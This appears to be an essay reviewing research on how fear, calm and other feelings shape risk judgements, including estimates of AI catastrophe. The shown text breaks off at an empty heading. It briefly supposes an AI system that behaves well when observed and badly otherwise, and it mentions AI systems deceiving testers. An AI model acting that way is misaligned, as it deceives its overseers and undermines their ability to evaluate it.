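# How Researchers' Emotions Affect Their Judgement of Risk

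## The question and the terms it needs

People who assess dangerous technologies have feelings about them. A virologist may dread a pathogen, and an AI researcher may feel hopeful, frightened or calm about the next system. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that feelings can change how risky people think something is, but most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public, and specialists may differ. Feelings could affect the probabilities researchers state, the problems they choose to study, and which hazards they report.

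Suppose two researchers read the same test results, which show an AI system behaving well when it is observed and badly when it isn't. One is frightened and puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10%. The other is calm and puts it at 1%. Fear may have raised the first estimate, or calm may have lowered the second. But the estimates may instead have caused the feelings, since anyone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe has reason to be afraid. Or the researchers may have started with different views of how new technologies usually turn out, which led to both their feelings and their estimates.

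Something similar happened in a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with an unusually good record on political and economic questions. The two groups had four months, and a financial incentive, to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. The organisers wanted to study persuasion and accuracy, not feelings, so the result can't show that emotion kept the groups in disagreement.

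### Affect, mood, emotion and calm

In research on risk, "affect" often means a quick, faint feeling that something is good or bad, such as the reaction many people have to the word "plutonium". An emotion such as fear is stronger and more specific, and it is about something. A mood is also mild, but it lasts longer and has no particular object, so a person can feel gloomy about nothing in particular. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of how feelings combine in judgement, uses "affect" more broadly to include moods and emotions.

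An integral emotion comes from the thing being judged, as when a researcher reads about a hazard and becomes afraid of it. An incidental emotion has some other cause but carries over into the judgement. Västfjäll and colleagues give the example of someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker holds out a photograph of a starving child. Distress at the photograph is integral to the decision about giving money, while the good mood from the sunshine is incidental. Both contribute to the overall feeling on which the person bases the decision, and people often mistake the incidental part for a reaction to what is in front of them. Similarly, a researcher who gets bad news from home in the morning may mistake the distress it causes for a reaction to a hazard they review that afternoon.

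An emotional stance is a person's or group's lasting way of feeling about a hazard, such as fear, hope or calm, whereas feelings of either kind can pass within the hour. The closest concept in the psychological literature is "chronic" integral affect, an enduring reaction to a specific target. Västfjäll and colleagues distinguish it from "episodic" integral affect, which a particular setting brings on, a distinction they take from 2001 work by Bodenhausen and others.

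Calm needs a more careful definition, because several different states look alike to an observer. Equanimity means staying calm while attending to a threat. The standard psychological definition comes from research on meditation, where *Moving beyond Mindfulness* (2014) describes an "even-minded mental state" towards all experiences, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. *Trait and State Equanimity*, which also studies meditators, helps distinguish this from not caring. It adds that the evaluation of a thing is decoupled from the automatic urge to approach or avoid it. On this account, an equanimous researcher can still judge that a catastrophe would be terrible, without automatically avoiding the thought.

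Indifference lacks that evaluation. An indifferent researcher may know the evidence well and not much care how things turn out. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle lists indifference, detachment, apathy and passivity among the "near enemies" of equanimity, which are states that people mistake for it. A person in denial, by contrast, avoids the evidence or explains it away. Some people are calm because they have studied a hazard and concluded that it is small. Their calm results from their estimate, so calm alone doesn't show that an estimate is too low, just as fear alone doesn't show that one is too high.

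### Probability, badness and acceptance

When people are asked how risky a technology is, they may mix up how probable a bad outcome is, how bad it would be, and whether they are willing to accept the risk. Only the probability is purely a claim about what will happen. How bad the outcome would be depends partly on values. For example, someone who counts future people who would never be born will consider human extinction far worse than someone who counts only people now alive. Whether a person accepts the risk depends on what there is to gain, who would bear the loss, and how much risk that person can tolerate.

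Fear can change how bad an outcome seems to a researcher, and whether they accept the risk, without causing any error in their estimate of its probability. Suppose the frightened researcher talks with the calm one and comes to agree that the probability is 1%. The frightened researcher may still want the project stopped while the calm one would go ahead. No forecast could settle this disagreement, because it is about what is worth risking.

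A remark by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, shows how far acceptance of a risk can differ from its estimated probability. People in AI often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Khan described her views as techno-optimistic because hers was only 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and add that her figure is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic.

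Strong feelings may make people neglect probability when they decide how much an outcome matters. Västfjäll and colleagues describe experiments by Rottenstreich and Hsee, published in 2001, in which people gave great weight to a small chance of an emotionally charged event, but not much more weight when the chance went up. For events that stirred little feeling, the weight rose more closely with the probability. Someone could give a sensible estimate of 1% for an emotionally charged event and then act as if it were 50%. So when frightened people in a survey rate a technology as "riskier", they have not necessarily misjudged the odds, and may instead be rating how much the outcome matters to them.

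### When an estimate is biased

A workable criterion is that an estimate is biased when it changes with something that carries no information about the hazard. A gap between two estimates is not enough to show this. Incidental emotions provide the clearest cases. In a well-known 1983 experiment, Johnson and Tversky used a newspaper article to induce a mood in people, and the mood influenced their judgements of unrelated risks. If the frightened researcher would have said 4% in a better week at home, then the estimate is partly the result of a bad week that has no bearing on AI.

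This criterion is useful because people can apply it without knowing the true probability. However, it can miss an estimate that is stable and wrong. It is also harder to apply to integral emotions, because fear of a hazard may be a response to real evidence about it. Whether such fear can then count as evidence is a separate dispute.

To measure a bias, we need a scale for comparing shifts in probability, and percentage points are a poor one. A rise from 1% to 10% makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, while a rise from 50% to 59%, also nine points, makes it only 1.18 times as likely. Log-odds reflect this difference. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The calm researcher's 1% has log-odds of ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and the frightened researcher's 10% has log-odds of ln(1/9), or about −2.2. These differ by 2.4,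 while the log-odds of 50% and 59% differ by less than 0.4.

Log-odds also suit the subject because of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. On this scale the rule is plain addition:

log-odds afterwards = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not. People who agree on that ratio should all shift their log odds by the same amount, wherever they started. If a feeling acted like a piece of evidence, it would add another term to the log odds, and the size of that term would be the size of the bias.

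Stated values of p(doom) lie very far apart on this scale. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put his above 95%. These values are more than 12 apart, though part of the gap may arise because people disagree about what counts as doom, by what date, and whether to assume that someone builds very powerful AI. The 2022 tournament used a narrower question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI as Normal Technology gives the medians as 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, which are 2.1 apart. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a span of 4.0. The experts therefore differed more among themselves than the typical expert differed from the typical superforecaster, so group membership explains only some of the variation.

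Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", but their argument is about evidence, not emotion. They hold that forecasters can only guess because they have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory to work from. If this is right, feelings could greatly influence the number, though it would take further evidence to show that they do.

### Checking estimates of something that has not happened

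Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on seven in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster said 70%, the forecaster is well calibrated. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so we can't use it to settle who is right about the risk of an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

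Some sceptics even deny that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the usual reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar. This reply works fairly well in geopolitics. No country has left the euro, but an exit could be compared with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. AI as Normal Technology dismisses them all, arguing that none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

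Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good general track record cannot stand in for calibration on the event itself. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event put to them, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, it would take on the order of a trillion. F and G differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities under 1%, and only slightly there, so luck on all the other events outweighs the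 difference.

The numbers are this large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100 of them, the luck would cancel, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. No human forecaster has a record that long either, so the argument still holds. It also means that overrating rare disasters has almost no visible effect on a fearful forecaster's score, while a calm forecaster who says 0% and is wrong once takes an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

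The remaining tests are indirect, and one uses related short-term forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares people's accuracy on these with their views of long-run danger. The correlations were all close to zero. The specialists, who were more worried, did better on AI progress. They had given an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July, while the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. However, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look harder for confirmation when they are less likely to face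 embarrassing feedback. The data fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with a sincere belief that the danger is some decades away.

Coherence is another test of estimates. Extinction by 2100 can't be less probable than extinction by 2050, and extinction from AI can't be more probable than extinction from all causes together. If estimates break such rules, at least one of them is wrong, but coherent estimates may still all be too high or all too low.

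The test closest to the criterion of bias is to change something irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. In a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When the organisers listed some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million, a drop of more than 13 in log-odds. AI researchers' answers differed less in a milder version of this test. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of the field, respondents got one of three wordings of the extinction question at random, and every wording produced a median of 5% or 10%, which are less than 0.8 apart in log-odds. This doesn't show that their answers would stay the same if their mood changed, and a stable median can hide a good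 deal of movement in individual answers.

All of these tests apply to estimates. A choice of research problem has no true value to compare it with, so the question there is whether alarm or comfort draws a researcher to a problem independently of its importance. Hazard reporting can fail even when the estimate is sound, because a researcher may judge a danger correctly and then tell nobody.

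## How good and bad feelings become risk estimates, even in experts

Psychologists explain how feelings enter risk estimates with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. On this account, when people are asked how likely a technology is to harm people, they often consult how they feel about it, which is quicker and takes less knowledge than working out the answer. They then give the result as if they had worked it out.

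According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), the name of a hazard calls up images, such as a cooling tower or a mushroom cloud for nuclear power. Past experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each image. These feelings form an "affective pool", which people consult to judge the hazard instead of weighing pros and cons or searching memory for examples. They use the same pool to judge both risks and benefits, so someone with bad feelings about nuclear power will tend to call it dangerous and also not much use.

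Researchers can observe the early steps fairly directly. *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) describes a method in which people see a word, give the first thoughts it brings to mind, and rate each thought from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The total measures affect. When the words were place names, the totals predicted where people went on holiday over the next eighteen months. Researchers have used the same method to study support for nuclear power.

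Feelings of this kind can outlast the information that produced them. In an experiment that Slovic recounts, people learned meanings for some Chinese characters, half pleasant, such as "beauty", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". They preferred the characters with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The experimenters then taught them neutral meanings, such as "desk", and told them these were the true ones, but the preferences stayed the same. If feelings about hazards persist in the same way, a researcher could accept a factual correction and still keep the feeling that came from the error.

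### Why risk and benefit look like opposites

The main evidence for the affect heuristic is that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. Cigarettes, alcohol and food additives tend to be rated high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays the reverse. Yet the benefit of driving to work, for example, has little to do with the chance of a crash. Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together across the things a society allows, because societies tend to ban very dangerous activities that do little good.

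In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic connected the pattern with feelings. They found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. But people might instead think carefully about the risks and benefits and then, when asked about the risk, answer with the risk minus the benefit. They would then rate a useful technology as less risky without relying on their feelings.

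Finucane and colleagues used time pressure to separate these explanations. Careful weighing takes longer than a gut feeling, so time pressure should strengthen the inverse relation if the relation comes from feelings. They had 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to explosives. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation.

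The difference was in the predicted direction but only approached statistical significance, even on a test for a difference in that direction alone. One reason may be that the hurried students weren't much faster, averaging about 4.4 seconds per risk rating compared with about 5.5 for the others. A clearer difference appeared when the researchers compared different students' ratings of the same item. Students who thought an item more beneficial tended to think it less risky, with an average correlation of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without. For nuclear power plants, it was −0.30 under time pressure and −0.07 without, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

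The second experiment tested whether people's ratings of risk and benefit come from the same feeling. If they do, learning that a technology is less risky should also make people rate its benefits higher, even if they learn nothing new about the benefits. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts were all of one type, describing either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

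In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the average rating of the attribute the text did not address moved as predicted. Individual students were much less consistent. The texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, did not change in 31%, and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Both predicted changes therefore occurred in under a quarter of all trials. The averages show a real tendency, but they can't reliably predict how any one person will respond.

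### What the replication found

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The average changes, again on a 10-point scale, were as follows.

| Content of the text | Prediction for the other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
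| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four effects appeared. The exception was that the low-benefit texts convinced people the benefits were small but didn't raise the judged risk. The same effect had also failed to appear for two of the three technologies in the original experiment. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. On this evidence, enthusiasm about what a technology can do may make it seem safer, but disappointment with it won't make it seem more dangerous.

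The link between the two ratings is now well established, but its cause is less certain, because neither team measured how people felt about the technologies before and after reading. Efendić and colleagues say they have not shown that affect connects the ratings. People might instead reason from one rating to the other, or understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The team also asked the American participants about their mood, and found the inverse relation somewhat stronger among those who were in a more pleasant mood. Västfjäll and others had earlier found a stronger relation after putting people in a bad mood. Few of the American participants felt bad, so the two results may be compatible, but they don't yet establish a simple rule about mood.

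In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) ruled out the possibility that people rate riskier activities as less beneficial only because they see both questions together and contrast the two. In a survey of young Swedish adults, one group rated only the risks of 64 activities and another rated only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 among people who rated both.

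A correlation of this size does not clearly show any error. The list ran from reading and drinking water to taking cocaine and ecstasy, and most people would agree that drinking water really is safer and better for you than cocaine. Someone who judged these activities accurately, without relying on feelings, could also give ratings with a strong inverse relation between risk and benefit. The argument that risk and benefit rise together applies to things that societies permit because they are useful, but several of the activities were illegal or widely condemned. The experiments with one-sided texts are therefore better evidence than any correlation across activities.

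Skagerlund and colleagues also looked for people who resist the pattern. They gave 41 university students a battery of tests, including three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. Students who did better on the puzzles showed a weaker inverse relation between risk and benefit. The correlation between the two was 0.44, and it fell to 0.32 after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. Skill with statistics made no difference once they had allowed for intelligence. With only 41 students this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a habit of checking first reactions may help more than knowing how to handle probabilities.

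### Dread, and the claim that experts are different

Psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards on many scales, helped identify dread as the bad feeling that matters most to perceived risk. Fischhoff and others published an early one in 1978, covering 30 activities and technologies, and Slovic reviewed it and later studies in Science in 1987. People saw radiation and toxic chemicals, which they associate with cancer, as riskier and more in need of regulation than activities that cause less dreaded harms such as accidents.

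Dread can make people rate a hazard as very risky even when they expect it to cause few deaths. In a 1979 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, lay people estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths per year of any hazard on the list, but they also rated it the riskiest. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because people seem to have included the potential for disaster in what they meant by "risk", and a hazard that kills few people in an ordinary year could still cause a terrible accident in another.

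Psychologists' measure of dread also covers more than a feeling. The usual score combines up to a dozen ratings, including whether people face the hazard voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills many people at once, whether it is certain to be fatal, and whether it threatens future generations or the whole world. A calm person could agree that an engineered pandemic has most of these properties. Heard and Rakow (2021) describe dread as a particularly affective dimension of risk perception, and there is some support for this. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, had Swiss students rate 41 causes of death, and the combined score correlated at 0.83 with answers to a single question about how much dread each cause aroused. But human extinction through AI would get a high score almost by definition, so we can't use the score to tell whether someone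 who assigns it a high probability does so out of fear.

Slovic and others contrasted the public with experts, whose ratings of risk closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths. This contrast became standard, and Pachur and colleagues repeat it as background to their study of lay people. The contrast suggests that experts use the affect heuristic much less, or not at all. But experts might only be taking "risk" to mean expected deaths, in which case they could feel as much dread as anyone else and leave it out of their ratings.

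There is limited evidence for the well-known contrast between how experts and the public judge risk. In 2002, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called it an urban legend and pointed out that it rested largely on a comparison involving just 15 experts. They came from fields including law, economics and geography, and few people could be expert on most of the hazards they rated, which included nuclear power, surgery and bicycles. Sjöberg reported that specialists' ratings depended on much the same kinds of factors as the public's. In 2001, Rowe and Wright reviewed the nine studies that compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. Where the two groups' judgements did differ, the groups often also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to be associated with different risk ratings.

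There is no good evidence that experts are less easily swayed than everyone else. They may still be, but we can't assume they are immune. Sokolowska and Sleboda's *The Inverse Relation between Risks and Benefits* (2015) more usefully treats expertise as one of the conditions that might change the relation. Studies of three professions give some idea of what those conditions are.

### Toxicologists, financial analysts and forensic clinicians

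Toxicologists are taught that the dose makes the poison, so they have a professional reason not to think of chemicals as simply good or bad. Lay people often ignore the dose. Hayakawa (2023) summarises a 1992 study by Kraus and others, in which strong negative feelings about cancer led people to see every exposure to a cancer-causing substance as highly and about equally risky. Slides by the psychologist Ellen Peters (2020) contrast the public with toxicologists, whose training leads them to take the dose into account.

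Expertise doesn't seem to remove the influence of feeling altogether. Slovic and others surveyed members of the British Toxicological Society and found the familiar inverse relation between risk and benefit in their ratings. They then had the toxicologists quickly and intuitively rate 30 chemicals, including benzene, aspirin and dioxin, on a scale from bad to good, and judge the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated bad, though one might expect similarly low ratings for every chemical at such doses. The median correlation was −0.50, so for a typical toxicologist the good-or-bad rating could statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in judged risk.

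This is probably the most striking result on experts, because the researchers had tried to remove most of the real differences in risk. But a correlation doesn't show how large the differences in ratings were. A toxicologist who rated every chemical close to zero, but dioxin slightly above aspirin, would still contribute to it. Some toxicologists may also have had good reasons for their ratings. Someone who believes that certain carcinogens have no safe dose, or that a regulator has set a limit too high, will reasonably consider those chemicals both worse and riskier, even at low exposures. Such beliefs less easily explain why the toxicologists with the strongest inverse relation between risk and benefit also tended to have the closest match between feeling and risk. That pattern across two different tasks suggests that some people rely on their feelings more than others.

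Financial analysts are a useful comparison because their field has a theory of how risk and return should be related. Investors generally want a higher expected return before they accept a higher risk, so the two should rise together across stocks. In work Yoav Ganzach published in 2000, analysts' judgements of familiar stocks followed this pattern. With unfamiliar stocks the pattern reversed, and analysts judged stocks either good, with high returns and low risk, or bad, with low returns and high risk. They presumably knew the theory in both cases. Ganzach's explanation is that they based both judgements of an unfamiliar stock on their overall attitude towards it, but judged familiar stocks using what they knew about risk and return.

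The third group of experts were experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who read another expert's assessment of a mental patient, Mr. Jones, and had to decide whether he should leave hospital. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Slovic explains that follow-up studies suggested the percentage made people picture one person who would probably hurt nobody, while the "out of 100" wording produced frightening images, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

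This looks like the clearest bias of the three, because the wording carries no information about Mr. Jones. However, the clinicians had been given the probability. Refusing to discharge a patient shows how much risk a person will accept, so frightening images may have made the clinicians less willing to take a 20% chance without changing their belief that it was 20%. In a related study by Yamagishi, people did misjudge which of two risks was larger. They rated a disease that kills 1,286 people out of every 10,000, or 12.86%, as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14%.

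All three professions showed signs of the affect heuristic, but none of the studies recorded how far a feeling moved an expert's stated probability. We therefore can't convert their results into log-odds, or use them to estimate how much of the gap between a frightened researcher's 10% and a calm one's 1% might come from feelings.

### Do remembered cases come first?

Bad feelings and bad memories tend to go together, so it is hard to know which of them is producing an estimate. The main alternative explanation to the affect heuristic is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone who knows three people with breast cancer and nobody with stomach cancer will conclude that breast cancer is more common, and can do so without relying on feelings.

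Pachur and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. In their first study, 33 students in Basel judged which of two cancers killed more people in Switzerland each year, for every pair from a list of 24. The students also rated each cancer on the characteristics that make up dread, and reported how many deaths from it they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Where both accounts made a prediction, the number of recalled deaths correctly predicted 74% of a student's choices, while dread predicted 54%, little better than chance.

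Dread was a better predictor when the researchers asked students how much public money the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer. It predicted these answers about as well as recalled deaths did. The second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death, gave similar results. Recall was slightly better than dread at predicting which cause the students thought killed more people (82% against 77%). The two were equally good at predicting the value students placed on preventing a death and which cause they thought carried a "higher risk of dying from it". So dread seems to matter less when people estimate a frequency than when they decide how much a death matters or answer a loosely worded question about risk.

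This is a problem for extending the affect heuristic to stated probabilities, since most of the evidence for the heuristic comes from such loosely worded questions. But recall is limited too, because most people know few people who have died of any particular cause. In the first study, recalled deaths favoured one cancer over the other in only a quarter of the pairs, while dread did so in almost two-thirds. About a third of the students in the second study fitted a model in which people first try to recall cases and turn to dread only if that fails, and another third fitted a model that combines the two.

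These studies measured what the students already remembered and felt. In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) varied both to test whether they affect judgements of risk. In his experiment, 143 Americans judged 11 causes of death. For each cause, they tried to recall either two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and half the time they also saw an upsetting picture, such as a car crash. People who had tried to recall eight deaths gave higher estimates of the national toll, with a median of 30,000 against 25,000, and would spend more public money to save a life. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

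Efendić then tested whether recalling more deaths makes people feel worse, and whether feeling worse leads them to give higher estimates. The data fitted this sequence, but the statistical support was only just sufficient and he calls for confirmation. If the sequence is right, the two heuristics are compatible, and feeling is a later step in a process that begins with memory. Slovic had suggested a version of this in 2000, in which remembered images influence judgement partly because of the feelings that come with them.

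The experiment wasn't a fair comparison, though. The pictures lowered people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale, so they had little chance to change anything else. The recall task had problems too, since in 63% of cases people couldn't think of a single death. The effect was also small. A rise from 25,000 deaths to 30,000 is a shift of about 0.18 in log-odds, much smaller than the effect of the answer format on the college graduates' estimates of extinction.

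Both accounts could be partly right, and which one causes the other could vary between feelings and risk estimates. Fear of a disease may make cases of it easier to remember, and a high estimate of its risk may itself cause fear. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of attitudes to climate change, notes that much of this research simply assumes that affect drives risk perception and not the reverse.

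Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so if people rely on their feelings when they can't recall examples, feelings should influence estimates of extinction risk more than estimates of cancer deaths. But researchers can recall things that resemble parts of such a catastrophe, such as an AI system that deceived its testers, a nuclear near miss, or a scene from a film. Efendić also found that the pictures had no effect when people recalled no deaths. People plausibly rely more on feelings when they estimate unprecedented risks, but the experiments on ordinary causes of death don't establish this.

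### When expertise protects

Ganzach's findings on analysts suggest that being an expert in a field matters less than knowing the particular thing one is judging. The same analysts related risk to return correctly for stocks they knew and incorrectly for stocks they didn't. An AI researcher may similarly know in detail how current systems fail but have only a general impression of systems that nobody has built, and so have little besides that impression to draw on when judging their risk.

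Quick feedback should help too, because it lets people notice when their feelings mislead them. A weather forecaster who overestimates the chance of storms out of nervousness will find out within weeks. Forensic clinicians get much worse feedback. If they discharge a patient who then attacks someone, they will probably hear about it, but if they keep a harmless patient in hospital, they never find out that they were wrong. People who rate the effect of a hundredth of a worrying dose get no feedback from ordinary cases, since any harm would be too rare to notice. In both professions, the signs of the affect heuristic appeared in judgements that experience could hardly correct.

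If experts' ratings do follow annual deaths, they can only do so for hazards with a record of deaths. An expert rating the risk of driving can look up how many people die in car crashes each year instead of relying on how they feel about cars. There is no such record for the first use of a new technology, or for an event that has never happened.

Some of the apparent protection from expertise may be a selection effect. Skagerlund and colleagues mention a study in which professional traders did better than other bank employees on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Trading may teach people to distrust their first reactions, or firms may hire and keep people who already do. If the difference comes from hiring and retention, years of experience in a field won't protect someone who lacked the habit to begin with.

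None of these studies tested AI researchers, so we can only infer from other professions how the findings apply to them. The findings suggest that expertise would protect some of their estimates from their feelings better than others. Researchers who forecast whether a model will pass a benchmark next year have relevant experience and past results to consult, and they find out within months whether they were right. When the same researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, they have no past cases to count and won't learn of an error in time to correct it. Their feelings could therefore influence the extinction estimate more, and that is the estimate people usually want from them.

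## What fear, anger and calm each do to judgement

The affect heuristic distinguishes only between good and bad feelings. A researcher who is frightened of an AI system and one who is angry with the company that built it both feel bad, so according to the heuristic they should both judge the system to be risky. Some psychologists think this is too simple, and that anger can make people judge risks to be smaller. Even if calm lowers people's estimates of risk, the lower estimates may not be more accurate.

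### Why fear and anger might have opposite effects

Early theories mostly predicted that any unpleasant feeling would make people more pessimistic. Johnson and Tversky's mood experiment fitted this view: a bad mood raised people's estimates of yearly deaths from many causes. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) proposed an alternative, the appraisal-tendency framework. An appraisal is a person's interpretation of what is happening, such as who caused it and whether anyone can control it. According to the framework, each emotion comes with typical appraisals, which people carry over to whatever they judge next.

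Lerner and Keltner took their list of appraisals from 1985 research by Smith and Ellsworth, who had people recall emotional experiences and rate them for pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, attention and expected effort. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but they differ greatly in certainty and control. Angry people tend to feel that they know what happened, that someone else is to blame, and that people can influence events. Frightened people feel unsure what will happen and think that circumstances will decide it.

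According to the framework, these interpretations persist until the person has dealt with the problem that caused the emotion, and in the meantime they affect judgements of unrelated things. Someone angry about a parking fine should therefore see other bad events as more predictable and controllable, and so as less risky, while someone frightened by a medical test should see them as riskier. Lerner and Keltner chose certainty and control because they correspond to the two main dimensions that psychometric studies had found in people's judgements of hazards: how unknown a hazard seems, and dread, which includes a perceived lack of control.

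Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four studies of these predictions. In the first, 75 students chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One response had a guaranteed result, such as saving 200 people, and the other was a gamble that might save everyone or nobody. Students who were generally fearful tended to prefer the guaranteed result, and those who were generally angry were more willing to gamble. In the second, 601 students rated their chances of experiencing good and bad events. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic and gave answers closer to those of happy students.

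In the third study, fear and anger differed most for "ambiguous" events, which people rated as neither clearly certain and controllable nor clearly uncertain and uncontrollable. In the fourth, the experimenters induced fear or anger and found the same opposing pattern, which is better evidence that the emotions cause the difference. The sense of control statistically accounted for part of the effect, as the framework predicts.

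### Fear and anger after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the framework on a hazard that people really feared. Their *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They used media coverage of the attacks to make some participants more afraid and others angrier. Fear raised participants' estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Participants' existing emotions showed the same pattern. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

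Participants in laboratory studies often have no strong feelings about the hazards they judge. *Security Perception*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), quotes researchers who point out that their own participants had strong feelings about terrorism and a lot of information about it. AI researchers are in a similar position with AI, although they have much more technical knowledge of it than the public had of terrorism.

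According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), participants put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Lerner called this an "overwhelming overestimation". Even 20% of the population would have been more than 50 million people, though some participants may have taken "directly affected" to include more than injury.

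Most estimates were far too high, so anger presumably made them more accurate by lowering them. But anger still biased the estimates, because watching an infuriating news clip gives a person no information about what terrorists will do next. If people had been underestimating the risk, the same effect would have made their estimates less accurate.

Some of the differences between people may have had better reasons. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) compared the same sample's estimates of terrorism and of routine risks such as violent crime. Living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates for terrorism but not for the routine risks, so general gloom doesn't seem to explain the difference. People near New York may have been more afraid of terrorism in particular, or they may have reasonably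 thought that their area was a likelier target.

### How much difference fear makes

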